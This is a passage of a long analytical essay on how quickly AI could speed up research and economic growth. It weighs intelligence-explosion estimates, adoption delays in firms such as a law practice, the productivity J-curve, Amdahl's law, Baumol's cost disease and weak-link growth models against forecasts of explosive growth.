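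AI could set off an accelerating loop in software research if r, the number of times software efficiency doubles when research effort doubles, is above 1. It may well be. The research group Epoch AI estimated r by comparing growth in the number of researchers with improvement in algorithms. Its central estimate for image recognition was 1.4, with a range of 0.8 to 2.4. For other software, its central estimates were 0.8 for chess programs, 1.1 for linear programming and 3.5 for programs that solve a standard type of logic problem. MacAskill and Moorhouse consider the chance of an accelerating loop roughly even.

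Other AI researchers are about as unsure. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace and colleagues (2024) asked published AI researchers about the argument that, if AI did nearly all research and development, technological progress could become more than ten times as fast within five years. The median respondent gave the argument a 41–60% chance of being broadly correct, the same as in surveys going back to 2016.

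The strongest objection is that the estimates of r attribute all the progress to the growing number of researchers, although their computing power was growing too. AI researchers need computing power because they test their ideas by training models. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, calculate that accounting for the growth in computing power divides r by about three, to below 1. Dividing the image-recognition figure by three gives 0.5, and even the top of its range falls to 0.8. Eth and Davidson reply that better algorithms also reduce the computing power each experiment needs, so AI researchers could run more experiments on the same chips. Ho and Whitfill propose settling the question with experiments, for example by giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of computing power. Until someone does this, nobody can say with much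 confidence whether r is above or below 1.

The time each improvement takes also limits the loop. Ord (2026) points out in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that most models of an explosion treat improvement as continuous, whereas a new AI system takes months to design and train. He calls the time for one trip round the loop the generation time. If it can't fall below some minimum, only a limited number of improvements can happen in a year, and capabilities can't approach infinity by a particular date, however large each improvement is. This makes the most extreme scenario less likely, but capabilities can still grow faster than exponentially, which Ord considers the normal case.

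A low r does not rule out rapid progress. Eth and Davidson consider a case in which r is 0.7 and the first doubling takes a month. The next doublings take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, so progress slows, but software still becomes about 30 times as good in under a year. Davidson and Houlden (2025) therefore treat the initial speed-up from automating AI research separately from the returns that follow when they simulate the same loop in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* The initial speed-up could matter more for society, because even one year at that pace would give institutions a great deal to absorb.

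### What AI laboratories measured in 2026

In 2026 AI companies published figures on how much AI speeds up their own work. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported that, as of May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged into its codebase. The share was in the low single digits before Anthropic released its coding tool, Claude Code, in February 2025. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. In a poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent estimated about four times as much output.

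Both figures probably overstate the gain. HotHardware's *Claude Is Rapidly Building Its Own AI Successor* notes that Anthropic admits this about the amount of code, and coding is only part of research. The fourfold figure comes from employees' estimates of their own gains, and their employer sells the product they were judging. Cunningham and colleagues report that technical workers surveyed by METR put their gains at 1.4 to 2 times. Such estimates can be badly wrong. When METR tested experienced programmers with the AI tools of early 2025, the tools slowed them down.

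The tools have improved a lot since then. Using several standard economic models, Thomas Kwa (2026) of METR estimated from the eightfold rise in code that coding agents alone had more than doubled researchers' effective output. This held in every model, assuming the new code was as good and as concise as the old. If it was worse, the true gain could be smaller. Others at METR disagree with him.

Anthropic compared the judgement of its models and its human researchers about what to do next in AI research. The 2025 models beat the humans about half the time, and Claude Mythos Preview beat them 64% of the time in April 2026. OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research computing power used to run coding models had grown 100-fold in six months. Companies are unlikely to devote that much scarce computing power to a tool that does not help, although the share may have started near zero.

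Cunningham and colleagues used such figures to ask whether AI progress had already begun to sustain its own acceleration. They multiplied three quantities:

- how much algorithms improve when research effort rises by 1% (about 1%);
- how much research effort rises when models become one point more capable;
- how many points more capable models become when algorithms improve (about 6.5 points for each unit increase in the logarithm of efficiency).

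The points come from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests of AI into one score. For progress to sustain its own acceleration, the product has to be above 1, which means each extra point has to raise research effort by more than 1/6.5, or about 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 16 points more than the model that Anthropic released with Claude Code in February 2025. If researchers became four times as productive between those two models, each point raised their productivity by about 9%. To reach 15% a point, they would have had to become more than nine times as productive.

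This suggests that the loop was not yet strong enough, and a fourfold gain is probably an overestimate. But the result depends heavily on how fast algorithms improve. Cunningham and colleagues assume algorithmic efficiency triples each year. They also list a 2026 estimate of tenfold a year, which would lower the threshold from 15% to about 7%, below the reported 9%. They think the effect of each extra point has been increasing, and they do not rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

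Most earlier work considered what would happen after AI had fully automated AI research. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) instead derives a condition from how fast AI is taking over research tasks. This condition is more useful for now because companies and outsiders can observe that rate before automation is complete.

### Proofs and experiments

AI has found new results in mathematics, where research needs no laboratory. In 2022, Google DeepMind's AlphaTensor discovered faster ways to multiply matrices, the grids of numbers that neural networks run on. In one special case, it improved on a method that had been the best known since 1969. Ord lists this as an early example of AI helping to build better AI. Cunningham and colleagues report that in more recent tests of AI research skills, models generally beat people given 8 to 40 hours for an optimisation problem,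 but solved few of the complex debugging problems.

The matrix result is evidence that AI can do more than rearrange what people already know. If the hard part of research is having the right idea, AI can sometimes do that part.

Mathematics is unusually well suited to AI. A computer can check a formal proof without any contact with the outside world, so an AI system can try thousands of approaches, find out immediately which ones work, and learn from the results. A biologist testing a new idea about a disease has to grow cells, dose animals or recruit patients, and then wait. In September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues wrote that AI might solve long-standing puzzles in mathematics while messier fields progressed slowly. We would expect success in mathematics whether AI were about to speed up all of science or only the parts that a computer can check.

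MacAskill and Moorhouse also expect a larger speed-up in mathematics and computer science than in drug development or particle physics. But they argue that the overall pace of progress is an average, so fast fields can make up for slow ones. Even with no progress in medicine, they say, enough progress in mathematics, computing and simulation could amount to a century's worth of progress overall. That may be true by some measure of knowledge, but it is a poor guide to how fast society will change. Most people would not notice a hundred years of new theorems, but they would notice a cure for Alzheimer's disease or cheap robots, which need experiments, factories and buyers.

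Their better reply is that AI can make experiments more productive by choosing which ones are worth running, reusing old data and sometimes replacing a laboratory measurement with a prediction. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold has predicted the structures of more than 200 million proteins, a task that would have taken laboratories many decades. This greatly sped up one step in biology, but the other steps are about as slow as before. AlphaFold mostly gives the final shape of a protein, and laboratory methods still provide finer details that matter for designing drugs.

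In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Dario Amodei (2024), the head of Anthropic, predicted that AI would allow biologists to make 50 to 100 years of progress in 5 to 10 years, which he called the "compressed 21st century". This tenfold speed-up matches MacAskill and Moorhouse's, but Amodei expects it in biology and medicine, where they expect slow experiments to hold back progress the most. He also counts the 5 to 10 years only from when "powerful AI" exists. He defines this as a model smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields, and repeats the definition in *The Adolescence of Technology*.

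In the 2024 essay, Amodei expects the effect of powerful AI to vary by task and to fall between two extremes. At one extreme, AI would transform the world almost instantly. At the other, a shortage of real-world data or resistance from society would make extra intelligence nearly useless. Economists ask how much an extra worker adds to a farm when the amount of land is fixed, and Amodei suggests asking how much extra intelligence adds when other things are scarce. Almost nothing else is scarce when proving a theorem, but the effect on developing a new drug depends on how much of the usual time is spent thinking and how much is spent waiting for results. Results from mathematics and coding can't settle that question, because that work didn't depend on waiting for patients to recover.

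## What slows the spread of a new technology through firms and institutions?

Inventions change society only once people use them, and faster research does not by itself speed up adoption. The best-known argument that AI will take decades to spread through the economy is *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University.

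They call AI "normal" but expect it to transform the economy as electricity did, while people slowly change their firms, professions and laws. They also think people can and should stay in control of AI throughout. They call this scenario the median outcome but don't give it a probability.

### Four stages, each with a speed limit

The table shows what limits the speed of each of Narayanan's four stages. The examples extend one from Jotwell, a journal in which law professors review each other's work.

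| Stage | Example from legal work | What limits the speed |
|---|---|---|
| Methods | A more capable language model | Computing power, cost, and researchers crowding around popular ideas |
| Applications | A legal research tool built on the model | Making the tool reliable where errors are costly |
| Early adoption | Some lawyers use the tool for their own work | Learning what it does well and changing habits |
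| Adaptation | Firms change their staffing and prices, and states change their rules | Getting many people to agree |

Developers improve a product by watching how it fails in use, so they improve it more slowly when failures do more harm. Google DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess in a few hours by playing against itself, because losing a game did no harm. Engineers also improved self-driving cars by collecting data from each round of driving, but this took more than two decades because they had to make each version safe before putting more cars on the road.

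A better model does little to shorten the later stages. Narayanan and Kapoor say their argument would hold even if AI methods could improve arbitrarily fast. When OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed many people in 2025, they told readers in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) not to treat the disappointment as support for their view, nor to count a breakthrough against it if one came the next day. By that standard, only evidence about how people use AI can refute their view, so AI's recent results in mathematics do not.

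Narayanan and Kapoor's main evidence comes from fields where mistakes hurt people. In earlier work, they listed about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting which defendants will commit another crime or which children are at risk of abuse. Most of these systems still used simple statistical methods that were decades old. They attribute this largely to safety, because it is hard to predict how a complex model will behave in every situation.

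Their leading example is a tool for predicting sepsis from Epic, a company that sells medical-records software. The tool looked accurate in Epic's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of sepsis cases and swamped doctors with false alarms. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, a treatment for sepsis, so the developers had in effect given the model the answer it was meant to predict.

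This gives hospitals a good reason to adopt AI slowly, but it is weak evidence that they do, because they installed the tool before finding out that it did not work. The list of 50 systems is better evidence, although it covers systems that make predictions about individuals, not the chatbots and agents that professionals can now start using on their own. Doctors had begun to do so by 2024, when a majority told the American Medical Association that they used AI. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that this included using software to transcribe dictated notes. Only 12% of doctors asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis, up from 11% the year before.

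### What they think in 2026

Narayanan's position had changed little by July 2026. In his keynote that month, he said that AI capable of a wide range of economically valuable work arguably already exists, and that the remaining barriers are outside the laboratory. He said people would remove those barriers over "a couple of decades", whether or not the models improve.

That is longer than many AI companies predict, but about as long as computing took, counting from the first mass-market machines, and only half as long as electricity took. Narayanan therefore disagrees less with those who expect a compressed transition than the word "normal" suggests. *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that "normal" is the wrong word if AI systems will be able to substitute for people in much of human endeavour within a few decades. That seems a fair criticism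 of the label, though it does not address the argument about delays.

Narayanan's claim that adaptation has not really started, even in software engineering, is harder to accept. Claude came to write most of Anthropic's code in about fifteen months. Anthropic is the easiest possible case, because it makes the tool, employs experts in it and has few old routines to protect. The shift to Claude writing code also does not by itself mean that the company is organised differently. Still, the example suggests the early part of adaptation can take much less than a decade.

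### A law firm buys an AI agent

The delays are easier to see in a single organisation. Suppose a firm of fifty lawyers buys an AI agent, which can carry out a series of steps by itself, to review documents and draft court filings. The lawyers can open it on their laptops that afternoon.

A law firm's AI agent has been trained on a great deal of law but has very little information about the firm itself. The firm's lawyers may know that one client will settle for an apology, or that a particular judge loses patience with long motions, but much of this tacit knowledge has never been written down. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI developers will often have to gather such knowledge sector by sector, and sometimes firm by firm. Client confidentiality slows this work, because the firm can't give its files to an AI company to train a model that its rivals will also use.

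Next, the lawyers have to find out when they can trust the agent. If it gets 70% of tasks right and they are always the same 70%, the firm can give it those tasks and keep the rest for its lawyers. If it fails at random, a lawyer has to check everything. Narayanan points out that the benchmarks his team examined give both agents the same score. When the team tested models that three leading companies had released over about two years, accuracy rose dramatically, but reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points. The gap may be smaller in newer models, but the firm would still have to test them on its own cases.

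Even a reliable AI agent cannot take responsibility for a legal filing. A lawyer has to sign it and answer for its mistakes, and so has to understand it. *Human by Law*, from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, collects similar rules from other fields. A doctor must make the final diagnosis even if an AI system has summarised all the evidence. An airline must use two pilots, however much of the flying the autopilot does. Such rules set a minimum amount of human work that better technology does not reduce.

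The firm also has to train its staff to write instructions, and partners need to learn which tasks to delegate to the AI. Junior lawyers used to learn the trade partly by reviewing documents, so the firm has to find another way to teach them.

Many law firms charge by the hour and promote lawyers who bill a lot of hours. An AI agent that does ten hours of review in ten minutes therefore cuts the firm's income, unless the partners find more work or change how they charge. Partners who did well under the old system would have to vote to replace it, so they have a financial reason to be reluctant even if they don't fear the technology.

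If the law firm keeps its routines, it will probably gain little from AI. Narayanan and Kapoor (2026), in *Why AI hasn’t replaced software engineers, and won’t*, divide much professional work into deciding what to do, doing it, and delivering a result that someone will take responsibility for. AI mostly speeds up the second part. In software, that part is coding and debugging, which Narayanan estimates is perhaps a third of the work. At the law firm, faster drafting would leave partners with a backlog of drafts to review. To benefit, the firm would have to move people from drafting to checking and advising, much as factory owners had to rearrange their machines to benefit from electric motors.

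Some obstacles lie beyond any one firm's control. *AI Won't Automatically Make Legal Services Cheaper* (Curl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026) describes the case of Upsolve, a non-profit that trained volunteers to help people answer debt lawsuits. More than 70% of people sued for debt lose because they never respond. New York has a simple form for responding, but it asks whether the defendant wants to invoke "laches", a doctrine about unreasonable delay that few non-lawyers have heard of. Upsolve feared that explaining the form might count as practising law without a licence. It won a court order protecting its volunteers, but New York appealed and a higher court threw the order out. An AI system could explain the form to anyone with a phone, but whoever offers the system could face the same legal risk.

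Lawyers have also pressed for tighter rules. LexBlog's *Lawyers AI and Access to Justice* (2026) reported in May that New York's legislature, under pressure from the organised bar, was close to restricting AI legal help. The bar's stated worry that faulty advice will harm consumers is reasonable. But the same rules protect lawyers' incomes, so the profession has little reason to end the delay.

### The productivity J-curve

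All this reorganisation costs money before it brings any in, and official statistics mostly miss what the money buys. Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson built a theory on this in *The Productivity J-Curve* (2021). Statisticians record a firm's purchase of a computer as an investment, but if its staff then spend a year working out how to use the computer, they record only the cost of the wages and not the value of the better way of working that the firm gains. Measured productivity therefore falls at first and rises later, in the shape of a J.

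An invented firm has 100 workers who each produce one unit a year. For two years, ten of them stop producing and instead redesign how everyone works. In the second year, the improvements made so far let the other 90 each produce 10% more. The ten then return to production, and all 100 workers each produce 25% more than at the start. The last column counts each worker's year on the redesign as worth one unit.

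| Year | Workers on the redesign | Units produced | Measured output per worker | Output per worker, counting the redesign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 100 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 10 | 90 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 10 | 99 | 0.99 | 1.09 |
| 3 | 0 | 125 | 1.25 | 1.25 |

Officially measured productivity falls by 10% and then rises by 39% in two years, although actual productivity never falls and rises by 25% in total.

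For a whole economy, the amount by which the statistics understate productivity growth is roughly

error = (i × gᵢ) − (k × gₖ)

Here i is unmeasured investment as a share of output, and gᵢ is the growth rate of that investment. k is the share of income earned by accumulated know-how, and gₖ is the growth rate of the stock of know-how. Early on, firms rapidly increase spending on reorganisation but have built up little know-how, so the first term is larger and the statistics understate growth. Later, the spending levels off while the know-how keeps producing income, and the statistics overstate growth. Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson found this pattern in American data, most clearly for software.

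The theory explains why a useful technology can be invisible in the productivity figures, but not how long that lasts. It also makes failure hard to spot, because if the ten workers in the example had spent two years on a redesign that did not work, the first year's figures would have looked the same. Arab News' *The long road to a post-AI world* cites a McKinsey survey in which only 37% of respondents said AI had contributed to their operating profits. The other firms may be near the bottom of the J, or they may have wasted their money.

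One test is whether firms that reorganise do better than firms that only buy the tools. According to Gilbane Advisor's *deployment failure, computing limits, scraping news* (2026), Syverson, Justine Hastings and Seth Zimmerman reported a clear gap between how widely businesses have adopted AI and the returns they expected. They argued that the value comes from coordinating across departments, which managers have to plan before adopting AI. *The pause before the gale* (2026) reports that Morgan Stanley expected the upturn fairly soon and thought the gains might be about to shift from spending on equipment to better ways of working, though the figures could not yet confirm this forecast.

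A faster transition would make the dip shorter but deeper, unless AI did much of the redesign itself. If the firm in the example did its two years of redesign in one, it would have to move twenty workers onto that work, and measured output would fall to 80 instead of 90.

### Can AI speed up its own adoption?

People who expect a short transition reply that many of these delays don't apply to AI, and they are right about some of them.

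AI runs on devices people already own, whereas users of the early internet had to buy an expensive computer and then put up with a slow connection and few websites. A new AI model reaches hundreds of millions of people on the day of its release. Narayanan and Kapoor accept this, but they distinguish deployment from diffusion and argue that instant access has probably made diffusion only "slightly faster".

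"Slightly" seems too low if electricity is the comparison. Much of electricity's forty-year delay was spent waiting for power to get cheaper and old plants to wear out, and the surge of rebuilding that followed lasted only about ten years. The fifty lawyers have no old plant to write off, so the ten years of rebuilding may be a better guide for AI than the full forty, although factory owners in the 1920s could also draw on earlier experiments with the new layout.

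AI companies can also update their products instantly, whereas a mill owner who wanted a better engine had to buy one. But switching to a new model is easy only for simple uses. *Swapping AI models is easier said than done* (Marshall, 2026) reports a VentureBeat survey of people who work on AI at companies with at least 100 employees. Almost half said their company had replaced the model inside a working AI system in the past year. Of these, 70% said the swap took at least a few weeks of extra engineering, and only 13% said it took almost no effort. Some companies had to go back to the old model. This work recurs every time a better model comes out, but weeks are very short next to the decades in the historical comparison. The survey doesn't show how long it takes to reorganise work around the model, because it asked about swaps in which the surrounding application stayed in place.

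Users can instruct AI in plain language, so they can skip much of the training that earlier software needed. GV's *When Agents Become the Customer (Part 1)* argues that people could reach AI agents by text message without learning new habits, though GV is an investment firm with an interest in such products. Nearly a year after OpenAI released its "thinking" models, which reason at length before they answer, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT users tried them on a given day. Narayanan and Kapoor cite this figure as evidence of how slowly people change. But use rose dramatically when GPT-5 began to choose the right model automatically, which suggests that a product update can sometimes increase use without requiring people to change their habits.

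Being able to instruct an agent in plain language does not help people who have not decided what they want. When someone hires a builder, describing the job can be a large part of the work. The law firm's partners can ask the agent in one sentence for a settlement offer, but they still have to agree with the client on how much to offer.

Unlike a steam engine, AI can help a firm install it. An AI agent can write the software that connects it to the firm's records. It could also read ten years of old cases and emails to learn how a firm's partners work, and ask them about the rest. That would reduce the delay from tacit knowledge, perhaps by a lot, because much of what nobody has written down as a rule can still be inferred from old files.

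So far, people do much of the work of fitting AI into firms. OpenAI sends its own engineers to customers such as the tractor maker John Deere to fit its models into their operations. One reason is that installing an agent involves more than code. Robert Feldt and colleagues at Chalmers University of Technology and Volvo point out that engineers have had decades to develop methods for writing software but have no equivalent for redesigning how an organisation makes decisions (reported in The Decoder's *AI agents aren't replacing software engineering but expanding it far beyond code*). AI could help develop such methods, but someone still has to permit it to change how the firm runs, and businesses are cautious about that. Stathopoulos and Smith (2026), in *This Week in AI*, observed in November that companies were giving agents more abilities while restricting where they could act.

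If old firms are too slow to adopt AI, new ones could replace them. A law firm that starts with AI agents and a few lawyers has no habits to unlearn, no partners who bill by the hour and no staff to retrain. This would avoid more of the delays than anything else on the list. New factories played a similar part in electrification. In the most extreme version, AI systems would run the new firms.

This kind of competition works best where anyone can enter the market. In most American states, only lawyers may own a law firm, which keeps out large, centrally managed businesses that might otherwise undercut existing firms. LegalZoom, which automates routine legal documents, faced lawsuits over unlicensed practice in 2011, 2015, 2017 and 2024, and had to change its business to settle some of them. The rules slowed the company but did not stop it. A marketing agency run mostly by AI would face few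 such barriers, far fewer than a hospital run the same way.

Narayanan objects to AI-run firms for a different reason. He says a world in which AI systems own companies and hire and fire people would be "already dystopian", even if the systems behaved as intended. This is a reason to forbid such firms, but it doesn't show that they would spread slowly. If governments allow them and they turn out to be cheaper, competition could bring them in quickly. Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi are more sceptical that change would happen this way. In a passage quoted in beSpacific's *AI as Social Technology* (2026), they mock forecasts in which AI dissolves "the dross and cruft of human institutions". New firms do need courts to enforce their contracts, banks to lend to them and customers who trust them, and they cannot replace all of those at once.

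AI therefore shortens delays most inside a firm, from buying equipment to learning how to use it. It has the least effect on how long it takes to change the rules on who may do a job and who is responsible for mistakes, because those changes require agreement among people, some of whom benefit from the delay. These delays have no fixed length. A legislature could pass a law in a single session to let AI systems explain debt-collection forms, but American air traffic controllers still use technology from the middle of the twentieth century, decades after better equipment became available.

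## Can a few slow steps hold back the whole economy?

Even if a firm, its customers and its regulators all agreed to use AI tomorrow, some of the work would take as long as it does now, and that part would limit the speed of the whole. Computer engineers have a formula for this, known as Amdahl's law, which they use to work out how much a program gains when only part of it runs faster:

overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

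Here p is the share of the original time spent on work that AI speeds up, and s is how many times faster that work becomes. Suppose a project takes 100 weeks, with 90 spent on thinking and writing and ten on waiting for test results. If AI makes the thinking and writing 100 times as fast, those 90 weeks shrink to about six days. The ten weeks of waiting remain, so the whole project goes only about nine times as fast. If waiting took up half the original time, the project could never go more than twice as fast, however much AI sped up the other half.

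A tenfold compression, such as a century of progress in a decade, is possible only if the steps that can't be sped up took no more than a tenth of the original time. In practice the limit is tighter, because the faster work still takes some time. If AI made the other steps 20 times as fast, the steps that can't be sped up could account for only about 5% of the original time. What matters is each step's share of the time rather than the number of steps, so an AI system that does nine of a project's ten tasks will save little time if the tenth is a three-year trial.

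### Steps that take a fixed time

In January 2020 Moderna designed its Covid vaccine within about two days of the publication of the virus's genetic sequence, so an AI that designed it instantly would have saved at most about two days. American regulators authorised the vaccine eleven months later, after trials.

But vaccines had usually taken around ten years, so most of the delay that had seemed fixed could be cut, with little help from AI. Companies ran stages of testing side by side and began making doses before they knew whether the vaccines worked, while governments carried much of the financial risk. The virus was also spreading so fast that the trials soon had enough cases to compare.

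Factory construction times have a similar range. In *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, Denain and Rivière (2026) found that a new factory takes six to nine months at best to build in China but two years or more in most Western countries. Tesla's Shanghai plant went from groundbreaking to trial production in eight months.

| Step | Typical or recent duration | What can shorten it |
|---|---|---|
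| Clinical trials of a new drug | Usually six years or more | Overlapping the stages, or accepting early signs of benefit |
| Nuclear reactor | About ten years for each of the two newest in Georgia, five or six in China | Building the same design repeatedly |
| Advanced chip factory | About three and a half years for TSMC's first in Arizona | Experienced builders and quicker permits |
| Car or robot factory | Six months to more than two years | Converting an existing plant |
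| Winter wheat | About nine months from sowing to harvest | For breeding only, growing plants under lights |
| Testing steel for power stations | Up to 100,000 hours, or more than eleven years | Extrapolating from shorter tests |

Wheat and steel take time to produce for biological and physical reasons. For reactors and factories, much of the difference in construction time between countries comes from experience, permits and money, which AI could affect only in part.

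The formula also describes a single project, whereas an economy has many under way at once. If AI found ten times as many promising drugs, each would still spend six years in trials, but after that ten times as many could reach patients every year, provided there were enough volunteers and clinics. Long steps slow progress most where each project depends on the results of the last. A steelmaker who needs to see how one alloy ages before designing the next can't save time by testing a thousand at once.

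### Cost disease

Economists make a version of the bottleneck argument about the whole economy. In 1967 William Baumol observed that the parts of an economy that improve fastest tend to shrink as a share of it. Farms and factories produce far more per worker than they did a century ago, but a string quartet still needs four musicians for half an hour. Musicians' pay has to rise anyway, or they would leave for better-paid jobs. So concerts become more expensive relative to food and cars, and a larger share of people's spending goes to whatever has improved least. Economists call this Baumol's cost disease.

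Aghion, Jones and Jones built the idea into a model of automation in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*. In their model, the economy needs many tasks, and people do each one until a machine can. Automation raises output by letting plentiful machines do more tasks and by concentrating workers on the tasks that remain. But the automated goods become so cheap that they make up a smaller share of spending, and the remaining human tasks limit output.

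In one of their examples, machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining tasks each year. The economy grows at a steady rate, and workers still earn about two-thirds of all income even when machines do nearly all the tasks. That fits the past well. American income per person has grown by about 2% a year for 150 years, through electrification, the car and the internet, according to Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026).

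### What infinitely good software would be worth

Charles Jones, one of the three, has since tried to put numbers on what he calls weak links, essential tasks that limit what everything else can achieve. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, imagine that machines become infinitely productive at some tasks while nothing else changes. If those tasks now account for a share c of the economy, output rises by a factor of

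(1 / (1 − c))^(σ / (1 − σ))

The symbol σ is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. If σ is 0.5, a 10% fall in the relative price of a task leads people to use only about 5% more of it relative to the others. If productivity in a single task became infinite, total output would stay finite when σ is below 1, because every task is then essential, but would become infinite when σ is 1 or above. When σ is 0.5, the formula reduces to 1/(1 − c), which has the same form as the ceiling on the speed-up of a project.

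The table applies the formula to Jones and Tonetti's two examples and to a more extreme one. Each entry is output as a multiple of today's.

| Tasks with infinite productivity | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software, 2% of the economy | 1.01 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| All cognitive work, taken as a third of the economy | 1.19 | 1.5 | 3.4 |
| Nine-tenths of the economy | 2.7 | 10 | 1,000 |

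Jones and Tonetti set σ at 0.3, which means unlimited free cognitive work would make the economy only about 19% larger (they report 18%). If σ were 0.75, output would more than triple. This makes σ one of the most important numbers in the debate, but nobody has measured it for an economy in which AI does most cognitive work.

Computers are the best evidence for a low σ. Jones (2026) points out in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that people have 100 million times as many transistors on their desks as in the 1970s but are not 100 million times as productive. A computer can invert a matrix almost instantly, but a person still has to decide which matrix to invert. This example is weaker evidence about an AI system that can also choose the matrix.

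Automation can still matter a lot in an economy with weak links. Jones and Tonetti estimate that if machines had taken over no new tasks after 1950, American businesses would have lost 87% of their productivity growth up to 2023. Most of the benefit comes from moving tasks from people, who improve slowly, to machines, which improve quickly.

They then run two simulations of the future in which automation speeds up research as well as production. If machines keep improving at the pace typical of American business, incomes in 2060 are only 13% higher than they would be if growth stayed the same. If machines everywhere improve as fast as in the computer industry, growth passes 6% a year by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. Incomes then become infinite before 2060, unless people must always do some essential tasks. The fast simulation starts in 2020 with growth at 4.2%, twice the long-run rate,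 so its dates are probably too early.

Both simulations set σ to 0.3, so the gap between them comes entirely from how fast machines improve and take over tasks. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) attributes much of the disagreement between the two groups to weak links, but in these simulations the pace of automation matters at least as much. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), a reply to Jones, forecasts growth of at least 30% a year by 2040, largely because its author expects automation sooner.

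The data on past automation are also shaky. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT's research tool to list the tasks in each industry and estimate when machines took them over, which they call a "heroic measurement". If automation was only half as fast as the tool reported, their minimum estimate of how much faster machines improve than people falls from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1.

### A low estimate without bottlenecks

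Daron Acemoglu made the best-known low forecast. In *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), he estimated that AI would raise multifactor productivity by no more than 0.66% over ten years. He multiplied the share of tasks that AI affects, which he put at 4.6%, by the average saving on each, about 14% (Fortune, 2024). According to MIT's *What do we know about the economics of AI?*, he estimated that GDP would rise somewhat more, by 1.1 to 1.6% over the decade.

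This result is low because Acemoglu expected AI to affect few tasks and to save a modest amount on each. Weak links play almost no part in it. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel disputed some of his inputs and arrived at 0.7 percentage points a year, about ten times his figure, according to Jones and Tonetti.

Both of Acemoglu's inputs reflect what AI could do when he wrote. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, objects that the estimate in effect assumes AI will stay at its 2023 capabilities for ten years. The objection is fair, because companies now give AI agents long tasks that the tools behind the 14% figure couldn't do. The estimate is still useful as a rough guide to what the early chatbots would have achieved by themselves. Acemoglu signed "We Must Act Now" in 2026, warning that the effect might be far larger, though he still had doubts about the speed.

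### Where the freed workers go

Jones and Tonetti's formula, which they present as a warm-up, leaves out what happens to people whose tasks machines take over. The full model does let workers move. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) use a similar calculation in *Explosive growth from AI automation* to show that the omission matters a great deal.

They suppose that machines become almost infinitely productive at nine-tenths of all tasks and that σ is 0.5. By the formula above, output rises tenfold. But the workers and equipment that used to do those tasks can now move to the remaining tenth, so each remaining task gets ten times as many resources. That multiplies output by ten again, for a 100-fold rise in total. Moving the resources multiplies output by ten at any σ, so with Jones and Tonetti's 0.3, output rises 27-fold instead of 2.7-fold.

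Moving people into the remaining tasks is harder than it appears from the arithmetic. If those tasks are nursing and wiring houses, millions of accountants and programmers have to retrain, and some won't, so the extra gain could take a generation to arrive.

Erdil and Besiroglu define explosive growth as 30% a year, roughly ten times the usual rate. By that definition, a 100-fold increase in output would be explosive only if it happened within about 17 years. Based on studies of how firms substitute machines for workers, they consider σ between 0.45 and 0.87 plausible, and they say that values below about a third could prevent a massive increase in output. Jones and Tonetti's value of 0.3 is just below that threshold. The two sets of figures don't strictly conflict, because firms can respond to expensive labour by automating more tasks, which makes machines and workers look more interchangeable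 than the tasks themselves are.

Their main argument for explosive growth, which does not rely on this one-off gain, is that if AI can do people's jobs, an economy can build more workers as well as more machines. Doubling both should roughly double output even with no new ideas. New ideas add to that, so each doubling of the economy takes less time than the last. Research alone can't sustain an acceleration in the whole economy, because new ideas get harder to find too quickly.

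Explosive growth also requires AI workers to be cheap. Assuming an AI worker needs as much computation as a human brain, Erdil and Besiroglu put the cost at about $15,000 at 2023 prices. At that cost, explosive growth is possible if people save and invest a fifth of the economy's output, as they do in many countries. If the brain's computation is at the high end of estimates, an AI worker costs ten times as much and explosive growth looks unlikely, at least until hardware gets cheaper. The calculation leaves out the cost of robots.

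They think none of the objections they consider, from regulation to shortages of land and energy, is likely to prevent explosive growth by itself. There is enough land and energy, for example, for the economy to grow about a hundredfold. They put the odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century at "about even". They warn against putting much confidence in that figure, because it depends on applying economic models far outside the conditions in which anyone has tested them. The fastest sustained growth they cite is China's, at about 10% a year, with single years near 15%.

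Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) simulates such scenarios. In the model, investment buys chips and better software, which automate a larger share of tasks. Automation raises output, part of which pays for more chips. Expanding too quickly drives up costs, which slows this loop. Users can choose how strongly the weak links limit output.

Epoch AI's researchers assume, however, that AI eventually automates every task. *GATE* can therefore show how growth might respond as the last human tasks disappear, but it isn't evidence that they will disappear. It also ranks all tasks on a single scale of difficulty, without separating manual from cognitive work, although robots have so far progressed more slowly than chatbots. On the other hand, the model leaves out AI's effect on research in other fields, which pushes its growth estimates down.

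### Robots that build robots

If weak links are mostly physical, automating physical work would be the fastest way to remove them. Forethought's researchers have argued that robots could build more robots and the factories to make them. Damon Binder of the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving has estimated how fast such an economy could grow.

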